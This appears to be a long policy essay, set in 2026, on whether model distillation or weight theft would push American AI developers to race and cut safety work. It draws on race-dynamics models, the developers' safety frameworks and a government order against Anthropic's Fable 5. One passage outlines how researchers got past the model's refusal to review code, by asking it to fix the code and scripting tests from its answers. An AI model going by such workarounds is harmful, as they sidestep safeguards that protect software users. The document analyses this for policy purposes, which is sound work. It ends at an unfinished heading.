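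A new export rule could slow Chinese developers further. Since 19 November the Commerce Department has required licences meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule targets computing power, whether or not a company uses distillation. Z.AI's model could now be delayed into 2027, and Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

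This evidence is thin, since it comes from a few unnamed people and companies miss release dates for many reasons. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week and said it matched models about three or four times its size. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that distillation methods were becoming more sophisticated. The safeguards may be making distillation more expensive for the leading firms even as more organisations take it up.

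### Whether any laboratory sped up or cut its safety work

There is no public evidence that an American developer released a model earlier, shortened its testing or moved staff away from safety work because of distillation. In its February report, Anthropic said it was responding by detecting campaigns, sharing information, checking accounts more strictly and making Claude's answers less useful for training. None of these measures concerns how fast it builds models or how long it tests them.

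In the week of the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the importance of keeping the American lead over China in AI. Trump had ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies in June to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. But the order's call for speed concerned the government's own use of AI, and nothing indicates that distillation prompted it.

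In September, Chen and Li cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were going along with the administration's protectionism. If they were right, Anthropic lost an outside safety check because of American controls on who may use its models. That could be seen as a side effect of the US response to distillation, though the article does not connect Anthropic's decision to distillation.

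The defences themselves have a smaller drawback. According to CNAS, many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning so that distillers can't train on it. This also hides the reasoning from outside researchers who want to study how a model reached a dangerous answer.

The developers' plans may have changed despite the lack of evidence. A company would have little reason to announce that it had cut its testing, and American developers already compete hard with one another, so any added pressure from China would be hard to detect. But the American developers had no pressing need to speed up. Distillation had not eliminated their lead, and by late November Chinese developers seemed more likely to fall further behind. The American response aimed mostly to slow the copier down. Hansen argues that preventing distillation would give the United States more time to develop its models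 safely.

### How much Chinese progress rests on copying

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), written at a research centre in Shanghai, makes the fullest case that the accusations are exaggerated. It accepts that distillation can be a shortcut. But a model's answers do not contain its architecture or the methods that make it cheap to run, and the centre argues that Chinese developers have made real advances in both. DeepSeek, for instance, developed new forms of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate the parts of a text to each other. The centre also thinks that American companies want the government to protect their investments from cheaper competitors.

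The centre's charge of double standards is only partly convincing. It points out that the American company behind the programming tool Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without saying so at first. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what the Chinese firms are accused of doing. A better comparison is with how American developers got their training data. CyberScoop notes that critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse them of taking other people's work almost entirely without consent or payment.

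American analysts who favour a tough response also admit that they can't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. Just Security acknowledges that the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory depends on it. According to CNAS, measuring the effect directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and scientific reasoning, which may be easier to distil, but their developers may also have put more effort into those skills because they are useful.

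CNAS infers from the scale of the campaigns that distillation must be working. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of that is orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of training its reasoning model, R1. A third would actually be about eight to 21 times as much, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If the exchanges were all about equally long, DeepSeek got 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than it is thought to have used in that one stage. The inference is much stronger for MiniMax, which accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges. These figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may well have taken more from other developers.

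The September advisory also has problems. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. The models they say Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

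Z.AI's delay is better evidence that at least one firm depended on distillation, because it suggests what happens when a distiller loses some of its access, but the anonymous source said the safeguards were only part of the cause of the delay. The campaigns probably saved Chinese developers time and money, particularly in the later stages of training, but the public evidence does not support calling distillation the core of their work.

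### What carries over to a weight theft

The defences that worked best against distillation would be useless after a weight theft, because a thief can run the model without querying the developer's copy. Closing accounts, hiding the model's reasoning and giving worse answers only hinder someone who has to keep querying the developer's model, as a distiller does. Limits on chips would be more useful against theft, since thieves and distillers both need chips.

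Beijing could defend distillation as normal industry practice, but no government could say that about breaking into a company and copying its weights. Beijing would have to deny involvement in the theft, and that denial might be harder to disprove. Anthropic identified the distillers partly from the weeks of records they left on its systems, but an intruder who copied the weights might have left few traces, or none that the company had kept.

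Distillation was also gradual. No American company lost its lead on a single day, so the government could put off hard decisions without obvious consequences. If it took 15 months to respond to a weight theft, recent trends suggest that free models would have caught up with the stolen one almost a year before the response. A sudden theft of an unreleased model would probably bring a faster and harsher reaction, so the mild response to distillation is weak evidence of how Washington would respond to such a theft. But the government would face the same trade-offs that kept DeepSeek off the Entity List. It would have to weigh punishing a Chinese organisation against its wider dealings with Beijing, and it could act more easily against an American developer than against a foreign thief.

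## Would the victim speed up to win back its lead?

Distillation doesn't seem to have hurried American developers, but a weight theft could take away most of their lead at once. Much of the writing on AI races assumes that the victim would then speed up.

A developer that is seven months ahead can use part of its lead as caution time, meaning time for safety work before it builds or releases a stronger model. Suppose it plans to spend three of the seven months testing its newest model and working on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend). Then a rival steals the model. The developer now worries that the rival could pull ahead during those three months, so it shortens the tests and moves staff and computing power to the next model. Its government may well encourage this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials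 might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Taking computing power from safety work would save the developer little time, though. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Each laboratory gives half its computing power to research on new capabilities, 5% to safety and the rest to customers. One more percentage point for capability research saves 0.11 months, so moving the whole 5% from safety would save only about half a month. By Gan's formula, moving 20 points from customers would save just under two months. Gan's inputs are illustrative assumptions, but if safety work does use so little computing power, a developer in a hurry would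 save far more time by cutting tests and delays than by taking computing power from safety.

### Greenblatt's sequence

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has sketched how a theft could start a race between governments:

1. An American laboratory builds a model that makes AI research about ten times faster. It does so for commercial reasons and protects the model poorly.
2. China steals the model immediately.
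3. The US government secures the laboratory, so China can't steal the next models.
4. China's AI research is now much faster too, so the United States races to build AI much smarter than humans in order to stay ahead.

In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Greenblatt explains why strong security is likely to arrive just after the theft it was most needed to prevent. On RAND's five-level security scale, he expects a model that speeds up research tenfold to have perhaps SL3 protection at most, and one that outperforms top human experts to have perhaps SL4, so a determined state could probably steal either. He expects security to be sufficient only for vastly superhuman AI. By then the rivals would differ mainly in computing power and in how quickly they could adapt to the models and use them.

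A worked example from the same online debate shows how such a theft affects caution time. At full speed, the victim can go from its current model to superintelligence in two steps of four months each. The rival has a fifth of the computing power, so it would need about 40 months for the same two steps. Without the theft, the rival would first spend about 18 months building the starting model.

| | Rival's likely time to superintelligence | Victim's pessimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate minus the 8 months the victim needs |
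|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 58 months | 17 months | 9 months to spare |
| Theft | 40 months | 5 months | 3 months too few |

On the likely figures, the victim would still have time for more than two years of caution after the theft. It races because it can't rule out the pessimistic figure and the consequences of being wrong seem enormous. All the numbers are invented, but judging from them, the victim's uncertainty about the thief could matter more than the theft itself.

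### A model of how careful the leader can afford to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reduces the acceleration argument to a short mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

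A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so its AI would succeed with at most that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can be that careful and no more:

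leader's safety = gap over the second team ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If two bitter rivals (enmity *e* = 1) have a capability gap of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If a theft lifts the second team's capability and cuts the gap to 0.1, the risk rises to 90%. If enmity is only 0.5, the same theft raises the leader's risk from zero to 80%.

How far this applies to a real theft depends on what makes up the gap. One unit of capability in the model equals everything a team could gain by abandoning all its precautions. A thief gets the weights but not the victim's chips or staff. If the American advantage in computing power adds more capability than any developer could gain by skipping safety work, the gap might stay above *e* even after a theft, and the leader would have no need to cut its precautions. Each team in the model also chooses only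 once, so it can't watch its rival and adjust.

Its most surprising result is that more information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams at maximum enmity, and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% when each knows both. A leader takes more risks when it can see that its rival is close. At lower enmity, however, the risk can be lower when each team knows both capabilities than when it knows only its own.

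Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, luck also matters, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage improves a state's chance of winning. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their safety drastically. Public information is safer than private information overall, except when decisiveness is high. This corrects Armstrong and colleagues, but it is not very reassuring here, because a victim learns from a theft that its rival is closer than it thought.

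In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a hostile state that is close behind the leader gambles on unsafe technology to overtake it, and the shared risk falls if the two draw level. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that a larger gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A theft between enemies could therefore make the thief more careful and the victim less careful. Which effect is larger depends on whether the leader or the laggard takes most of the risks, and the models differ on that.

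### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff. But it also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

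Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict it either. The researchers had registered hypotheses about both effects in advance. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents, with the odds of an unsafe choice almost twice as high after an opponent had chosen unsafely.

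The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were further ahead made unsafe choices less often, but this was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead didn't reduce unsafe play. The risk also fell on individual players, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone. The imitation result may be more relevant to a theft, since a victim that believes the thief is racing without precautions would have a similar reason to drop its own.

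### Safety frameworks that look at rivals

The leading developers publish frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all left themselves some room to weaken their safeguards if other developers' safeguards are weaker.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

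This clause doesn't fit a theft well. An intelligence agency that runs a stolen copy isn't obviously a frontier developer, and OpenAI might be unable to confirm much about how the agency uses it. A public announcement would also reveal the theft. The clause would apply more naturally if a Chinese company retrained the stolen model and released it. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would then barely constrain OpenAI, since a thief may remove the safeguards altogether. The test of overall risk would still matter, because OpenAI's safeguards would continue to stop criminals and others without access to the copy.

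In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if "another actor" passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent measures. A thief could easily count as such an actor. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It still promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. After a theft, Anthropic could argue that it still led because it had more chips and a better model on the way, but executives who wanted to move faster could just as easily argue that the lead was gone.

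Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is the loosest of the three. It treats some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, a condition Google could invoke without a theft.

These frameworks also contain security requirements, and a theft would be strong evidence that the victim hadn't met them. Applying the frameworks consistently would give the developer a reason to hold back its next model until it had fixed its security, but a company under pressure would probably find it easier to cite the clause about rivals.

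### The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal limit on how quickly AI can help build its successors. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger frontier model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. His estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

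A thief who steals the model during the wait can ignore the rule and use the copy for AI research from the first day, while the company that built it has to hold off for two or three months. Members of Congress could easily object to this weakness in the rule.

The wait might actually shrink the victim's lead only a little. If the thief has a tenth of the victim's computing power, and research speed depends only on computing power, the thief gets about as much done in 60 to 90 days as the victim could in six to nine days. This calculation is crude, and its ratio compares the two countries as a whole, while the gap between two particular laboratories could be smaller or larger. But a government that understood this could keep the wait in place and work on restricting the thief's access to chips. The proposal lets the agency lengthen the wait and does not mention shortening it, so supporters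 could at least make a hurried exemption difficult by leaving the law that way.

The political case for the wait would be harder to maintain after a theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) presented coordinated slowing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei's answer to worries about China, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A theft would weaken that answer. The proposal already had little support, as Terry (2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

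Anthropic has also committed to trying a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay a developer's arrival at the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. A voluntary wait is easier to abandon than one required by law, and a company that had just had its best model stolen would probably be tempted to abandon it. But it would gain little time by doing so, and domestic rivals would notice that it had broken its promise when keeping it became inconvenient.

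### Why a victim might slow down instead

A developer races partly for the advantage of having the best model. If rivals can copy each new model soon after it is finished, that advantage doesn't last, and spending billions of dollars to build one makes less sense.

Gan finds an extreme form of this effect. If every laboratory published all its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would raise the danger for itself as much as for everyone else. Progress that took 18 months in a race would then take 69, the same as under a rule that bound every laboratory. A theft is far from this ideal because the thief takes one model on one day, shares nothing in return, and may use the copy in secret. Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, so a victim that slowed down alone would gain little safety.

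Self-interest can also restrain rivals who have drawn level. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that face a shared risk of disaster whenever the better of their models gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is high enough, waiting can be in each company's own interest. The leader runs ahead to a chosen distance, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Companies that are level both pause, unless they have already gone too far beyond what is safe. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

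So a theft that produces a tie need not start a race if both sides take the danger seriously. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before anybody responds. This problem applies strongly to theft, since a thief working in secret on a stolen model is about as well hidden as a competitor can be.

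Fixing its security could also slow the victim. Engineers would have to rebuild systems and check who had access, and managers might stop some work until they were sure the intruder had gone. Greenblatt is sceptical about a natural pause of this kind, particularly if AI is advancing fast. He also points out that a pause might come too early, before the models that most need careful study exist.

A victim can also try to preserve its lead by holding the rival back. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. In July the company called for tighter controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Lobbying doesn't require a company to cut its tests or to slow down, so a company could easily lobby and speed up at the same time.

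### Whether better security would encourage racing

Some participants in online AI safety forums extend the argument about copying. They reason that if theft makes winning less valuable, preventing theft makes it more valuable. A country whose weights are secure can expect to keep its lead for longer. Its rival can no longer count on catching up through theft, so it has more to lose by falling behind. Both then have more reason to race.

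A related argument is that a state that can't steal its rival's model also can't check how good it is, and might race out of fear of a threat that doesn't exist. The American atomic bomb project is an example. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to act, but Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying later that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

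Critics of these arguments have made several replies:

- A developer builds its next model mainly to sell it, so the risk of theft hardly discourages it in practice. The choice is then between getting strong security before a dangerous model exists and getting it afterwards.
- Inspecting a rival's nuclear weapons doesn't give the inspector any. Stealing a model does, and if the model can do AI research it also helps the thief build the next one.
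- Rivals could test each other's models through a controlled online service, without getting the weights. They would have trouble proving, however, that the service ran their best model at full strength.

The commercial reply seems strongest to me for companies, because a victim can keep selling its model after a theft. It works less well for a government, which cares about the lead for its own sake. The argument from knowledge has some force, but theft is a poor way to reassure anybody, because only the thief learns much about the other side.

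Economists have studied the effect of protecting secrets, though not secrets as valuable as frontier weights. Ivan Png found that after American states strengthened their trade-secret laws, large companies and those in high-technology industries spent more on research. This supports the view that firms invest less when they expect to lose what they discover. But Png studied lasting changes in the law, and a developer that had lost one model but repaired its security would have less reason to expect further losses.

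Whether a company can win back its lead after a theft can depend on whether it still has customers. American Superconductor, which made control systems for wind turbines, lost software to its biggest customer, the Chinese company Sinovel, in 2011. Sinovel also stopped paying for its orders. American prosecutors later said American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce, as a result. Unlike a company in that state, a frontier developer that kept its customers could spend its way back into the lead.

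More generally, competition can raise or lower research spending. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a finding that the relation is an inverted U, with some competition stimulating innovation and more of it reducing the incentive to innovate. None of this evidence separates spending on speed from spending on safety, the distinction that matters most in an AI race.

### Klaus Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

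The American decisions in January and March 1950 to build the hydrogen bomb are the best-documented case of a state speeding up after a rival stole its most valuable technology. The spying affected the two decisions differently.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos during the Second World War and gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium design. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of that design. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test. Aircraft detected the radioactive debris within days, and President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September.

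The test set off an argument in Washington about a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an intensive effort to build it. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. On 31 January 1950 Truman publicly directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

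Fuchs had confessed in Britain a week earlier, on 24 January, but Truman seems to have learned of it only after making the announcement. British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February. Truman's January decision was therefore a response to the Soviet test, which the spying had probably brought forward by a year or more, rather than to the discovery of the spying.

In the weeks after Fuchs confessed, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was level with them or even ahead on the hydrogen bomb, because he had attended a conference about it at Los Alamos in 1946. On 24 February the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, sent Truman a request from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for all-out development. On 10 March Truman secretly made the programme a matter of the highest urgency and approved preparations for production. This was much closer to the reaction that the acceleration argument predicts,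 because the news was about the theft rather than another Soviet test.

The loss was smaller than feared, because the hydrogen bomb design Fuchs knew about didn't work, as calculations at Los Alamos showed later in 1950. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach in 1951, when Fuchs was already in prison. The United States tested a device based on it in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first comparable bomb three years later.

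Truman's advisers could find out what Fuchs had known, but not what Soviet scientists had done with it. A developer that lost its weights would have the same problem. But the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use the stolen plutonium design, while a thief with a finished model and enough chips could start using it immediately. The victim would therefore have more reason for fear than Truman's advisers had in 1950. It is also unclear how much the March order sped up the work, because the main obstacle was the lack of a workable design, and the Korean War brought a much larger military budget from that summer.

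## Would the government take over the laboratory or lock it down?

A developer that loses its weights has shown its government that it can't protect them, so Washington might decide to guard the next model itself. In a lockdown, the government would leave the company in private hands but limit who may work on, see or use its models. In a nationalisation, it would take ownership or direct command of the company or its computing power. There are also milder steps, and a government could combine several.

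| Step | Legal power | Effect on speed | Effect on openness | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security terms in government contracts | Ordinary purchasing rules, for companies that want the contract | Small cost | Little | Little |
| Government staff or testers inside the company | The company's consent | Later releases | More secrecy about tests | More testing, mostly by the state |
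| Vetting staff and limiting foreign employees | Company policy, security clearances, export rules | Fewer people on the next model | Less exchange with researchers abroad | Loses safety researchers too |
| Export controls on a model | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Lost sales, but no limit on training | Foreign users lose access | Foreign testers lose access |
| Compulsory direction | Defense Production Act | Faster or slower, depending on the order | Depends on the order | Could add safeguards or remove them |
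| Merging the leading projects | Consent, or strong pressure | Disruption first, then more chips for one team | Much less | One team's standards apply to all |
| Nationalisation | Almost certainly a new law | Long disruption | State secrecy | Depends on who governs |

The effects in the last three rows are guesses, because no American government has yet tried those steps on a frontier developer.

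### What the law allows

Contracts give the government limited leverage over developers. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration told all federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American business, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic challenged the label in court, and by May investors valued the company at $965 billion. A developer could also refuse a demand for military-grade security, although it would get less sympathy after a theft.

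During that dispute the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain label. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the act's reach depends on what the government demands. The government can use it to collect information, as President Biden did when he required developers to report on their training runs and weights. It can also require a company to fill government orders first. Whether it can make a company supply something it doesn't already sell, such as a model retrained without safeguards, is much less clear. An order to rebuild a laboratory's systems against foreign spies might meet the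 same objection. The act was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it again.

Competition law needn't prevent developers from merging their projects, because the Defense Production Act protects companies that cooperate under a government-approved agreement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a literal reading of the act would let the government control developers so closely that it would resemble nationalisation, but that lawyers dispute this reading. Seizing a developer outright would be harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't take over steel mills to avert a strike without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for what it takes, which for Anthropic alone would be close to a trillion dollars.

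*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argued that no agency could restrict access to frontier models, or classify AI research, unless Congress explicitly gave it the power. Nine months later the Commerce Department restricted access without any new law.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that would use it to defend software. The security agencies were already uneasy. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut the company off when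 asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

A reported way around one of Fable's safeguards, not a theft, prompted the government's demand. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had asked the model to review some code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary about this. At 1 p.m. the next day, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

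The commerce secretary's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, because American export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

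Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not give details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow workaround. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also mentions a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the workaround. Nobody has explained the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it with the company.

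On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day.

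According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department.

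### Objections to the order

Anthropic argued that the workaround revealed nothing special. It repeated the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw on eight other models, and all of them could produce the same result, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

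These tests come from an interested party, but outside specialists largely agreed. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by Monday 15 June, 76 people had signed a letter to the administration that said the order took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". One signatory, Katie Moussouris, had read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She said in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* that the prompts worked because they were requests a defender would make, so blocking them would also make the model worse at repairing software.

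Officials thought Anthropic knew its safeguards could fail and hadn't taken a warning seriously. One told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company had taken "the wrong fork" at every decision. The dispute over the telecoms company gave officials some reason to distrust Anthropic's judgment, but that hardly explains why the order also covered Anthropic's own engineers.

The order also faced strong legal objections. The Commerce Department often sends private letters that tell a chip company it needs a licence for a particular Chinese customer, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three published opinions in which the department had said that using software remotely is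 not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

After a theft, the government could restrict which employees may handle the weights, and it would take less legal risk than it did in June. Someone who receives a weight file has the technology itself, whereas a remote user gets only the model's answers. A January 2025 rule had also extended export controls to weights, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

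### What a similar order would do after a theft

The government took almost 15 months to issue a policy on Chinese distillation, but only one day to act against Anthropic after Jassy's call. It could move this fast because the company was within its jurisdiction and it could legally act by private letter. A theft would give the government a much stronger reason to act, but it would probably explain its decision less fully, since the evidence might come from spies.

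Such an order would take the model away from customers while the thief kept a working copy with no safeguards. The complaint about disarming defenders was debatable in June, but it would be hard to answer after a theft, because software makers would need the developer's copy to find flaws before the thief did.

A lockdown after a theft would also be harder to lift. In June, Anthropic could offer a fix for the specific fault that had worried officials. No fix would undo a theft, so neither side would have an obvious point at which to call the problem solved. Officials might end the lockdown once the stolen model was out of date, but by then the laboratory would have a newer model to protect.

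The order probably made companies less willing to report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress told Nolan that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government. Executives who remember what happened in June would have good reason to delay reporting stolen weights.

### Requests to go slower

The government can also slow a developer without issuing an order. In late June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first, and OpenAI complied. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. An official had already said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. In October President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a federal task force on AI, according to Fortune's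 *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The administration also asked AI companies to pause work on breaking encryption, which keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. One reason was that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the request came after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress towards breaking some encryption. It is unclear whether all three companies paused the work. The NSA has since said that it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

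Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in their joint statement of 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If VandeHei is right, the mere possibility of a theft led Washington to ask American laboratories to slow down, the opposite of what the acceleration argument predicts. But the request covered only one dangerous line of research.

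### The spy ring in Canada and the 1946 Atomic Energy Act

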